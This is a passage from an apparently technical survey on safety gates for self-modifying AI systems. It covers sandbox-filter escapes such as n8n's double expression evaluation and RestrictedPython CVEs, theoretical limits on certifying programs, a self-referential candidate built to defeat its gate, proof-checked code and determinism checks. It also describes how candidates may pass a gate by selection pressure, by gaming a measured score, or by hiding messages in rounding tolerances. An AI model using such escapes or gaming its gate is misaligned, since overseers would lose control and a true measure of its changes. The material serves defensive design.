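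n8n also had a flaw that did not depend on any gap in its list. Its users can build public web forms with several pages, and a later page might greet visitors by the name they entered earlier. Cohen and Fogel found that n8n evaluated such a page twice. The first evaluation inserted the visitor's answer as plain text. The second searched the finished page for expressions and ran any that it found, including expressions that the visitor had typed as an answer. No login was necessary, because the forms were public.

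The second evaluation was safe only as long as the page contained no text from visitors, and the first broke that assumption, so Cohen and Fogel's description of each evaluation as safe on its own is imprecise. Stricter rules on expressions would have limited the damage but not removed the flaw, since an expression that followed them could still have read data from the workflow. n8n removed the second evaluation and lost no features, because the first had already processed every intended expression.

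In a self-modifying system, the same mistake can occur whenever a candidate writes text that a later stage treats as code. Suppose a new update function saves a configuration file, and the next version runs the formulas in it. As with code passed to `eval`, the whitelist does not examine those formulas, so the gate has to apply the whitelist again wherever text becomes code. Alternatively, the system can store only numbers and fixed options in the file, so the next version has no formulas to run.

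### Testing a filter with 1,932 scripts

These escapes show that particular filters had gaps, but they don't measure how much ordinary or hostile code a filter handles correctly. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* reports a more systematic test of the trapped-ion filter. The filter first checks the script's syntax, comparing calls and imports with a blocklist. It then simulates the script on software models of the instruments and compares each voltage, frequency and pulse with limits the operator has set.

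The designers had assumed that the agent might make mistakes or pick up malicious text from a log, but would not attack the filter. They dropped this assumption for the test. They assembled 1,932 scripts, some by hand and some with a language model, and predicted the outcome of each. About 250 more tests targeted internal interfaces such as the single-use tokens that authorise each call. The test ran on working control hardware at the University of Maryland, but without trapped ions.

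The scripts included 631 realistic calibration programs, and the filter approved all of them. If these are representative of normal work, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. A likely reason is that calibration programs have no use for the constructs on the blocklist. The paper instead attributes the result to the filter being deterministic, but a deterministic filter can reject a harmless script every time.

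The other 1,301 scripts included requests that the filter blocked, evasions that it approved and programs that the simulator couldn't evaluate. The filter stopped every intended command that exceeded a configured limit, whether the script gave the value directly, in machine units or as a total accumulated over a loop. This part of the filter worked well because it checks what the commands do rather than how the code expresses them. But it applies only to devices and limits that the operator has configured, and the paper counts approvals outside that scope as matters of responsibility rather than misses.

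The researchers counted three remaining gaps against the system. Hostile scripts could get past the syntax check by expressing a forbidden operation in an unfamiliar form. The simulator did not reproduce every feature of the devices, so its record of a script's behavior could differ from what would happen on the hardware. A separate tool that scanned the agent's files could also run a script before any review, and no list of constructs can prevent this because the script doesn't have to pass the filter to run.

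Every evasion that got through used at least one indirect form, such as a second name for a function, a chain of helper functions or an unusual import. None of the 631 calibration programs used any. A whitelist limited to the direct calls in the calibration programs would therefore have blocked all of these evasions and accepted every calibration program, which supports the researchers' plan to adopt one.

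The separation was perfect partly because the hostile scripts were written to get past a blocklist, which required indirect forms, and none were written to get past the proposed whitelist. The researchers plan a long period of normal operation to learn how often legitimate code uses the same forms. Legitimate code for other tasks might use them often. The better steel-mill controllers, for example, defined small helper functions, which a strict rule against indirection would reject.

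### Earlier sandboxes and maintainers' warnings

Python once included a module, `rexec`, for confining code from within the language. Its developers disabled it in 2003 because they knew of holes they could not readily fix. Cohen and Fogel cite two other precedents, Java's SecurityManager and vm2, a widely used JavaScript sandbox. Java's developers deprecated SecurityManager in Java 17 after years of escapes and patches. It checked a program's permissions as the program ran and did not filter syntax, so its history shows how hard it is to confine code inside a shared process rather than how well a whitelist works. The maintainers of vm2 deprecated it in 2023 after repeated escapes. It later returned, and a new escape followed in 2026.

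Maintainers now often warn users not to rely on their filters alone. RestrictedPython's maintainers describe it as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". It defines a subset of Python in which a host program can accept input, and they advise separate measures to protect the application and the server. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes the local executor in smolagents as "not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote one for untrusted code. When Checkmarx reported an escape through the `eval` function in pandas, the pandas maintainers replied that they had never designed the function for untrusted input.

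These statements are good evidence of the tools' purpose but weaker evidence of what a whitelist could achieve, because a maintainer has reason to be cautious when each host program chooses its own guards and modules. Users may also expect more than the maintainers promise. NVD's entry on smolagents 1.14.0 describes the flaw as undermining a "core security boundary", while the current documentation states that the executor is not a sandbox.

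### What the cases show about strict whitelists

Cohen and Fogel conclude that "AST enumeration cannot be a security boundary". They argue that each new version of a language can add syntax, so any list of dangerous constructs becomes less complete over time. This is convincing for n8n's filter, which accepted whatever it did not list. They also cite Jinja2, a system for filling in text templates, whose blocklist of attributes had to be repaired in late 2024 and again a few months later. But a whitelist rejects new node types by default. Cohen and Fogel recommend whitelists, though with a separate process around them, because an attacker may still find a harmful combination of permitted constructs. Judging whether a whitelist can be a security boundary therefore requires looking at how whitelists have failed, and their examples provide little evidence about that.

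The JavaScript library expr-eval, which has more than 250 dependent packages, evaluates mathematical expressions and was meant to be safer than JavaScript's own `eval`. It restricted the form of an expression but not the functions the expression could call. *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, reports that an attacker could place arbitrary functions among the values available to an expression, and the library would call them. The fix added a whitelist of permitted functions and required developers to register any others.

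The Agenta escape is stronger evidence because it worked even though RestrictedPython rejects by default. But it shows the danger of whitelisting a large library, not of whitelisting in general.

RestrictedPython's flaws are more informative, since its maintainers review each permitted construct and it has been in use for many years. GitLab's *CVE-2023-37271* (2023) describes an escape through generators, functions that produce values one at a time. Generators gave access to the running program's internal state, including parts outside the restricted code. NVD's *CVE-2023-41039*, from the same year, records that Python's string formatting could read objects that the restrictions should have protected. The maintainers had permitted both constructs without anticipating everything they could do.

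Another flaw came from the interpreter. Python 3.11 introduced `except*`, a way to handle several errors at once, and RestrictedPython permitted it from version 6.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) explains that a bug in Python could make the interpreter treat an object as the wrong type when a program used `except*`, which could let restricted code escape. The fix removed `except*` from the permitted language. Reviewing the syntax more carefully would not have helped, because `except*` was harmless as documented.

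The most recent of these flaws shows that a whitelist does not always reject new syntax. In 2019, Python 3.8 introduced a new kind of function parameter by adding a field to an existing node type, which RestrictedPython already permitted. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55830* shows that RestrictedPython versions up to 8.2, from May 2026, did not check the new field, which let restricted code substitute its own function for one of the guards. The gate should therefore whitelist fields as well as node types, and reject any permitted node that has anything in an unfamiliar field.

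Some whitelist failures do less damage. asteval, an evaluator for Python expressions, made certain error types available to programs but did not catch those errors itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-55244* (2026) rates the flaw as affecting only availability, meaning an attacker could interrupt the service but not read or change its data. A candidate that can crash a self-modification gate poses the same risk, so the gate should count a crash as a rejection.

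The number of known escapes does not show how much safer whitelists are, because a filter that fewer people attack will have fewer known flaws. At least four teams reported at least six CVEs in n8n in three months, while the four RestrictedPython flaws described here span about three years. But several teams were examining n8n at the same time.

The cases support Cohen and Fogel's conclusion for filters that accept by default. Relying on a whitelist that permits a large part of Python is also unwise, since generators, string formatting and error handling have all led to escapes. There is much less evidence against a whitelist that permits only arithmetic, assignments, simple functions and a few approved calls. The robot controller's first update function needs no imports or attributes, and its two ordinary parameters need none of the newer fields. A whitelist written for that function would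 have rejected the constructs behind all four of RestrictedPython's flaws.

Even with such a short list, safety would depend on the software that runs the accepted program. Multiplying a gradient by 0.01 calls compiled code inside NumPy, and a bug there could let a program do something its syntax tree doesn't show. This is much less likely than a gap in a long list of attributes, but no whitelist can rule it out, so the accepted program should run behind an isolation boundary.

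## What no inspection of a program can decide

A whitelist controls what code can reach, such as files, the network or the gate itself. Suppose somebody wrote a perfect one, with no gaps in the list and no bugs in the interpreter underneath. It would still accept this version of the robot controller's update function:

```python
def update(weights, gradient):
    step = 0.01 * gradient
    return weights + step
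```

The minus sign has become a plus, so every update now makes the controller worse, even though the program only touches two lists of numbers. A whitelist can restrict which resources code can reach, but it can't determine whether the code's results are acceptable.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) points out that using only approved interfaces is a property of a program's behaviour, which no algorithm can decide exactly for arbitrary programs. A whitelist checks the program's text instead, so it rejects a harmless program that contains a call to `open` in a branch that never runs. This works for file access because opening a file takes particular constructs, which the list can leave out. A whitelist can't exclude bad learning rules in the same way, because they need only the arithmetic that good ones use.

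### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A parser can check whether a program contains a `while` loop, because that depends only on the text, but Rice's theorem applies to whether the program ever moves the weights by more than one unit, because that depends on what the program does.

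The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Now suppose that a function `is_safe` could always tell whether an update function ever moves the weights by more than one unit. To find out whether some unrelated program, `puzzle`, stops, one would only have to write

```python
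def update(weights, gradient):
    puzzle()
    return weights + 1000
```

and pass this text to `is_safe`. If `puzzle` runs forever, the last line never executes and the weights never move, so the function is safe. If `puzzle` stops, the function is unsafe. The answer from `is_safe` would therefore reveal whether `puzzle` stops, for any `puzzle` at all, and Turing showed that nothing can do that. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the general proof, in which any behaviour with the property in question can take the place of the last line.

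The theorem rules out an inspection method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to judge, including the three-line update function with the wrong sign.

### Rulebooks and certificates

Rice's theorem rules out a gate that always reaches the right verdict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gate that may search for evidence as long as it likes, and treats acceptance and rejection separately. The result uses three definitions:

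- A plan is a program in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- A norm divides all plans into permitted and forbidden ones, according to what an observer can see them do.
- A checkable rulebook is a finite set of rules that backs every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can check and always finish checking.

The simplest norm prohibits a single operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. A rulebook can cover every violation of this norm, because the certificate is the number of steps after which the safe opens, and the gate can check it by running the plan for that long. But no rulebook can cover every plan that never opens the safe. The proof again uses a plan that simulates some machine and opens the safe when, and only when, the machine stops. A complete rulebook would contain a certificate for every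 such plan whose machine never stops. One could then alternate between running the machine and searching for a certificate until the machine stopped or a certificate turned up. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Two other norms are harder still: that a plan publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and that it eventually answer every request. No rulebook can cover all the plans that either norm permits, or all the plans it forbids. A finite record can't even confirm a violation of the second norm, because a request unanswered for a million steps may be answered at the next.

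Pérez-Acle gives a plan that nobody can currently certify. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The conjecture is unproved, but it has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The plan passed every test of up to a million steps. A proof of the conjecture would certify it, but a plan built on any other open question of the same form would raise the same problem.

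A checker that certifies only safe programs will always miss some safe ones, however many rules it has. For any such checker, there is a program that searches for its own certificate and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. The checker can't certify this program without being wrong, so the program never takes the forbidden action and is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers that were 64 to 409 characters long, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

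A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gate can run the plan for the permitted number of steps, *T*. The gate can't always be faster than that, because a plan can run the gate on its own text and then do the opposite of the verdict. Any verdict reached well before *T* is then wrong for that plan, so a quick check must sometimes err or decline to answer. The finite memory of real computers helps only in principle, because at 64 bits per number, the robot controller's 240 parameters alone have 2¹⁵³⁶⁰ possible settings.

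### What the rulebook theorem leaves open

A gate needs only a checkable list that includes every plan it must accept and none that it must refuse. Any other plan can be on the list or off it, so the gate doesn't have to classify every plan correctly. A whitelist can provide such a list. So can the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

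Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs a crude list admits, using tiny machines whose behaviour a computer can work out completely. The rule "reject anything that contains the forbidden operation" admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states and 47% of those with five. The share will probably keep falling for larger machines if their instructions are equally random. Ordinary programmers don't scatter forbidden operations through code that never runs, so the rule should reject a much smaller share of safe real programs.

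In a further experiment with 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the longest unsafe programs, but a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but less so about a self-modifying system, where hundreds of rounds of selection may favour whatever passes the gate, even if nobody sets out to defeat it.

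Whether a requirement can be certified also depends on how it is worded. "Never deletes the old weights" has no general certificate, but "saves a copy of the old weights before it writes anything else" has one for a given input. A finite record of the run shows whether the copy was saved first, and nothing the program does later can change that.

### A candidate that runs its own gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to the loop of proposer and gate. The proposer offers a candidate *q* to replace the current program *p*, and the gate must always finish and either accept or reject it. Every program has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. A perfect gate would accept *q* exactly when its true score is higher than *p*'s.

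No such gate exists, even for a very simple score that gives a program 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current version outputs 0, and the proposer offers this candidate:

```text
run the gate on (current version, this candidate)
    gate accepts  -> output 0
    gate rejects  -> output 1
```

The candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The candidate has to contain its own text, which is possible by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate, and a proof that searching for an improvement is no easier than judging one. Even a gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, and may read the proposer's code, fails on some proposer. They also checked the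 main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Scrivens proves a separate, information-theoretic limit for classifiers of parameter changes.

Randomness does not let a gate escape this limit, even if the gate may err up to a third of the time on any candidate. Every run of such a gate ends, so an ordinary program could go through all possible sequences of coin flips, calculate the probability of acceptance and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which is impossible.

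Hiding the gate's code makes the defeating candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the proposer sees more verdicts. Letting the gate change its behaviour over time doesn't help either, because for each state it can reach, there is a candidate that defeats it.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a terminating algorithm as the theorems define one. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on judgments from outside the loop. But the gap in coverage isn't evidence that people judge programs better than an algorithmic gate does, and a human reviewer couldn't certify the Goldbach plan either.

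A kind of perfect gate is possible again if there are limits on the running time of each candidate, the number of candidates and the time the proposer takes to produce each one. The gate can then run everything and pick a candidate that scores higher within the time limit. The self-referential candidate fails because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than any candidate is allowed.

The guarantee now applies to the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. For example, the current version might solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for any to count under the time limit on each. An update then makes one task fast and breaks another, so the measured score rises from 0 to 1 while the true score falls from 10 to 9. After five such updates both scores are 5, and the gate has accepted every update even though each lowered the true score. This can happen without a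 hostile proposer. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-evaluating with a larger time limit, which would expose the broken tasks.

### A language in which every program stops

These results forbid a gate that is sound and also accepts every good program. They allow a sound gate that rejects some good programs, and one way to build it is to restrict the language. A very small language might have numbers of fixed size and three kinds of statement:

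```text
name = arithmetic on names, numbers and approved functions
if comparison: statements
repeat K times: statements      (K is a whole number written in the program)
```

It has no `while` loops, no functions that call themselves and, unlike DrugClaw's sublanguage, no lists that grow. The gate can therefore calculate a limit on the running time from the syntax tree alone. An assignment counts as one step, an `if` as one step plus its contents, and a `repeat` as K times its contents. This program halves a step size until the error falls:

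```text
step = 1
repeat 50 times:
    if error(step) > old_error:
        step = step / 2
```

It takes at most 1 + 50 × 2 = 101 steps, provided the approved function `error` counts as part of the comparison and always finishes.

Fixed counts are inconvenient for data of unknown length. Suppose K may instead be a variable, with its value fixed when the loop begins, and numbers may be of any size. Every program still stops, but not necessarily soon:

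```text
x = 1
repeat 100 times:
    repeat x times:
        x = x + 1
```

The inner loop doubles `x` each time, so the program performs about 2¹⁰⁰ additions. At a billion per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. The gate still needs a time limit, even though the program is certain to terminate.

Neither version can express a search that continues until it finds something. This excludes the Goldbach plan, but also any legitimate search whose length nobody can bound in advance. The language can't express its own interpreter either. If it could, one could write a program that takes a program's text, runs that program on the same text and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns, which is impossible. A gate that runs arbitrary candidates from this language must therefore be written in a more powerful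 language, which matters little if the gate sits outside the system.

Knowing that a program always terminates is not enough to determine what it computes. A function that checks whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes needs only bounded loops, but proving that it never returns "no" would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven.

### Programs that come with proofs

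The gate could require the proposer to supply a proof that a program is safe, instead of having to work this out itself. Finding a proof may be very hard, but the gate only has to check it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this arrangement well. An invented argument does no harm, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. The checker can be a small program that people have verified separately.

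This does not contradict the theorems, because the gate still rejects good programs that come without a proof. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new version beats an old one, the proposer may have to prove that the old one never succeeds, and no method can do that in every case. They trace the design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

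The practical objection to proofs about real software used to be that they took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) weakens that objection considerably. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from each library's existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. A proof covers every input up to a stated size, not just the ones a test generates.

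EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the tested program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points and assume a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. The proof checker Rocq verified them, and the work took a few weeks. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove.

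The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No one will read them all, which is fine if the checker is trustworthy. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Verification can also extend to other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

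### The property proved and the behaviour wanted

All of those no-crash proofs could hold for a decompression library that returned the wrong file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The update function with the wrong sign has this kind of fault.

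Proofs can cover logic errors if somebody has written down the rules. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. *log who watches the watchers* describes ten AI agents that wrote their own implementation of zlib and proved it correct in Lean. Compression is a favourable example because it has a standard and because decompressing a file should return exactly the original. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling what the software should do.

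*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends speaking of verified properties rather than verified software. The proofs need no human review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker do, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. In a self-modifying system, the proposer also must not be able to change the specification or any other part of the gate.

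Some useful properties of the robot controller are easy to prove. The update function that shortens its step for large gradients moves the weights by 0.01 × min(*L*, 5), where *L* is the length of the gradient, so each step is at most 0.05, apart from rounding. A proof checker would not accept this argument for every gradient until the author fixed the division by zero at *L* = 0.

Proving that the robot avoids the obstacles is much harder, because it requires a mathematical model of how the robot moves as well as of the code. The result would also depend on how a collision is defined. Scrivens's definition uses only the robot's centre, so there could be a valid proof that a controller avoids collisions even though it drives the robot's edge through an obstacle.

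## Running code twice and comparing the results

A determinism check would accept the update function with the wrong sign, because the function makes the controller worse by exactly the same amount on every run. The check does help a gate compare candidates fairly and lets an auditor replay an earlier decision. It also exposes programs whose results depend on something besides their declared inputs, such as the clock, the network or a file left over from an earlier run.

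Suppose the current controller reaches its goal in 70 of 100 simulated runs and a new version reaches it in 73. If the two versions started from different random positions, the difference could easily be luck. Starting both from the same 100 positions removes much of that luck, provided the simulator always does the same thing from the same start.

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, build a comparison like this into the gate of a robot agent that revises its own written instructions. The gate replays the old and new instructions on the same task with the same seed, and rejects the new ones if they can't reproduce a success, though the output need not be identical. In one experiment, successive rounds of revision solved 0, 1 and then 0 of 10 tasks, so a gate that tested only the middle round could have accepted a change that succeeded by chance. In another, all three replays failed,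 under the old instructions as well as the new. The seed sets up the simulated scene, but it probably doesn't fix the replies of the language model that plans the robot's moves. None of the revisions passed the whole gate.

An audit needs good records as well as repeatable code. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) recommends keeping the starting state, the configuration, the path the run took, the gate's verdict and the resulting state. The proposer doesn't have to be repeatable, since the gate can store the code the proposer wrote. An auditor then only has to rerun that code and the gate.

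### The procedure

In pseudocode, the check looks like this:

```text
fix the inputs, random seeds, settings and software versions
repeat k times:
    restore the same starting files and start a new process
    run the candidate on every test input
    record the outputs, the changed files and any errors
    write the record in a fixed order and compute its hash
any two hashes differ  -> reject
all hashes agree       -> go on to the next check
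```

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Identical records give identical hashes, and with a good hash function, different records practically never do. Comparing hashes of the raw bytes also avoids false mismatches caused by "not a number", a special value in floating-point, the usual computer format for decimals. This value doesn't equal itself, so an ordinary comparison would report a difference between two identical runs that produced it.

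The usual value of *k* is two, and the gate learns more if it chooses the second run carefully:

| How the second run differs | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|
| same process as the first | leftover state, such as a global variable |
| new process | randomised hashing, unseeded random numbers |
| different clock setting | a result that depends on the time or date |
| network switched off | a download |
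| different number of threads | the order of additions |

Comparing two candidates fairly and finding hidden inputs require different set-ups. If the clock is fixed at noon, a program that reads the time gives the same answer twice and passes. This is fine for comparing candidates, but it hides the program's dependence on the clock. To find hidden inputs, the gate should change one condition at a time between runs and keep the rest fixed.

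The gate's designer also has to decide whether it should compare side effects. If it compares only return values, a program can write different files on every run and still pass. If it compares files too, it rejects the time-stamped score log from *Hyperagents*. The gate could delete the time stamps before comparing, but a program could then put anything in that field without causing a mismatch.

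Effects outside the test environment are a bigger problem, because a program that sends an email will send it again on the second run. Mandl and colleagues argue that irreversible effects may need to be controlled before they happen. For a determinism check, this means replacing live network replies with recorded ones or cutting off network access.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Many harmless programs fail the check. This one adds up three numbers:

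```python
total = 0.0
for name in {"speed", "angle", "force"}:
    total = total + value[name]
```

The braces create a set, whose order depends on a hash of each string. Python randomizes string hashing in every new process, so the loop may visit the names in a different order each time. Replacing the set with a sorted list fixes the order.

The same feature affected a real self-modifying system, described in *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). In that system, up to three language models each propose a patch in a separate container. A gate rejects patches that don't apply, don't compile or are too large, then picks one of the remaining patches at random. The seed for that choice was Python's hash of a string that contained the generation number. Nobody had set `PYTHONHASHSEED`, the setting that fixes string hashing, so the choice was repeatable within one process but not between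 processes.

Bhutani and colleagues point out that using the generation number as the seed would solve this. They consider the problem a minor source of variation compared with the language models' sampling, which is fair. But the fault was in the gate, so a test that only repeated the candidates would have missed it.

Threads can also make two runs of the same code give different results. If two threads write to the same list, the order of the entries depends on which writes first, and that can change with the load on the machine.

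The order would not matter for sums if computers added exactly. Double precision, the standard 64-bit format for decimals, keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. As a result,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

Both lines of arithmetic are valid ways to add the same three numbers. In a 16-bit format that GPUs often use, even 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048.

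### Why GPU results depend on the batch

A server that runs a language model processes requests from many users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batch size changes the arithmetic. The GPU adds up a row of numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the GPU splits the row between several processors to keep them busy, then adds the partial sums. If there are many requests, it gives each processor a whole row.

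Adding the row 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶, 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding each half separately gives 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶, which add up to 0, while the exact answer is 2. In real models, the differences usually affect only the last digits, but a language model chooses its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a difference changes one token, that token becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

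*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines sent one input to a large model 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its most likely token and so used no deliberate randomness. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Thinking Machines attributes the variation mainly to changing server load, which changes the batch size. People had often blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Servers that use ordinary processors have the same problem.

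Repeating a run under fixed conditions won't reveal whether the results depend on those conditions. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on checking stored text representations, reports that repeated runs were identical, but changing the batch size shifted the values by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, a value could change by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch.

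Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit if they used the same GPU model, software versions, weight format, division of work between GPUs and batch size. The exceptions were a few kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) for weights stored as compressed integers. These used atomic addition, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. An auditor who knows the rest of the set-up therefore needs only the batch size for each step.

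The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. For one type of block in a small language model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared.

Training is harder to repeat exactly than running a finished model because computing gradients uses atomic addition more often. If a candidate learning rule trains a large network on GPUs, two legitimate runs may produce different weights, and a gate that requires identical weights would then reject the rule. The robot controller avoids this problem because a single processor thread can update its 240 numbers in a fixed order.

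### What identical results cost

One remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even when another order would be faster. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with 32 requests, these kernels raised the time for one step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. In longer tests, they cut tokens per second by up to 74%.

Zhao and colleagues instead fill every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the ordinary fast kernels always use the same order of operations. This took 32.6 milliseconds per step. The method works well on a busy server but wastes most of the computation when only a few requests are active, and it doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware or with different kernel versions.

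Estimates of the slowdown from determinism vary widely. For the kernels from Thinking Machines, Cankaya puts the throughput loss at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for a baseline version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can slow a whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating tokens the fast way, checking them with a fixed order of additions and redoing any that differ, so that only the requests that need determinism are slowed by it.

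Newer papers report much lower overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training and inference kernels that are batch-invariant and deterministic with "minimal performance overhead", and *Detent* (2026) claims "near-stock speed" in its full title. For training, *DASH* (2026) found that the deterministic mode of one common operation could lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and made that operation up to 1.28 times faster through better scheduling. *CertiSum* (2026) aims for identical training results across different hardware platforms. Exact repetition is now probably practical for a developer who controls the whole system, but someone who rents a model through a public service usually can't insist on it.

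### A gate for AI-written GPU code

Language models now write GPU kernels, so a gate can test those kernels for batch dependence. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published AI-written kernels that process batches. In 19 of them, the result for an unchanged input depended on the batch. These kernels can pass ordinary correctness tests, which accept small numerical differences.

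Bao and colleagues built a gate with two relevant checks. One analyses the source code, using a syntax tree if the code is Python, and rejects a kernel if the batch size affects how it divides a sum. The other runs the kernel on the same input in several different batches and compares the results bit by bit. On 200 candidates, running the code caught 55% of the confirmed violations, analysing it caught 83%, and the two together caught 92%. The analysis wrongly rejected 2% of the good kernels, and the whole gate took about 10 milliseconds per candidate.

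Running the code did worse because it covers only the batch sizes tested. The analysis can find a dependence that appears only at other sizes, but it looks for known patterns and missed some violations that running the code caught. When kernel-writing agents worked with this gate, the share of their correct final kernels that were batch-invariant rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their speed advantage.

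### Exact equality or a tolerance

Exact comparison is simple and doesn't require deciding how large a difference matters. It works for text, whole numbers and calculations in a fixed order. If repeated runs of legitimate code differ in the last digits, the gate can instead accept differences up to a tolerance. It then has to store the numbers themselves instead of a hash, since a change in the last digit produces a completely different hash.

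Almost equal values can still produce different hashes if they are rounded first. For example, 0.4999999 rounds to 0, but 0.5000001 rounds to 1. *Signed but Steerable*, which compares compressed codes, therefore also tests a guard width, a margin within which the verifier accepts a value near a boundary.

Karvonen and colleagues show how to choose a tolerance from data. Their method checks whether a provider runs the model it advertises. The verifier feeds the provider's output through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. They set the tolerance using honest runs on various GPUs, and treat any larger deviation as suspicious.

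This method detects large changes reliably. If a provider stores the weights with only 4 bits each to save money, 300 tokens are enough to separate its output almost perfectly from honest output. Small changes can fall within the tolerance and go undetected. For one model, honest runs on two types of GPU differed so much that the method could no longer reliably detect a 10% increase in the setting that controls randomness. Detection recovered when the verifier used the same set-up as the provider, so it's better to narrow the range of honest variation than to widen the tolerance to cover it.

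Cankaya notes that a tolerance could also let a dishonest operator hide messages or unreported computation in differences that the verifier dismisses as rounding. Statistical methods can limit how much an operator hides this way but can't prevent it entirely.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose the gate lets each of the robot controller's 240 parameters differ by 10⁻⁶ between runs. The whole vector can then differ by √240 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.000015, far less than the permitted radius of 0.0073. But if the system retrains after each approval and the differences all point the same way, 500 rounds would move the parameters by about 0.0077. The gate can prevent this by installing the weights it tested instead of training them again.

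Mandl and colleagues prefer to compare only the properties that later steps use. For a coding agent, these might be the tested behaviour, the interfaces, new dependencies and security findings, so two differently written patches can count as equivalent. For the robot controller, the gate could compare whether the robot hit an obstacle and how close it came. This avoids most false alarms from rounding but misses differences in any property that nobody listed.

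### How many runs it takes

Suppose a program gives its usual answer on 99% of runs and some other answer on 1%. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them deviates, which happens about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). Running the program twice therefore misses the problem about 98% of the time.

With *k* runs, the chance that at least one deviates is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

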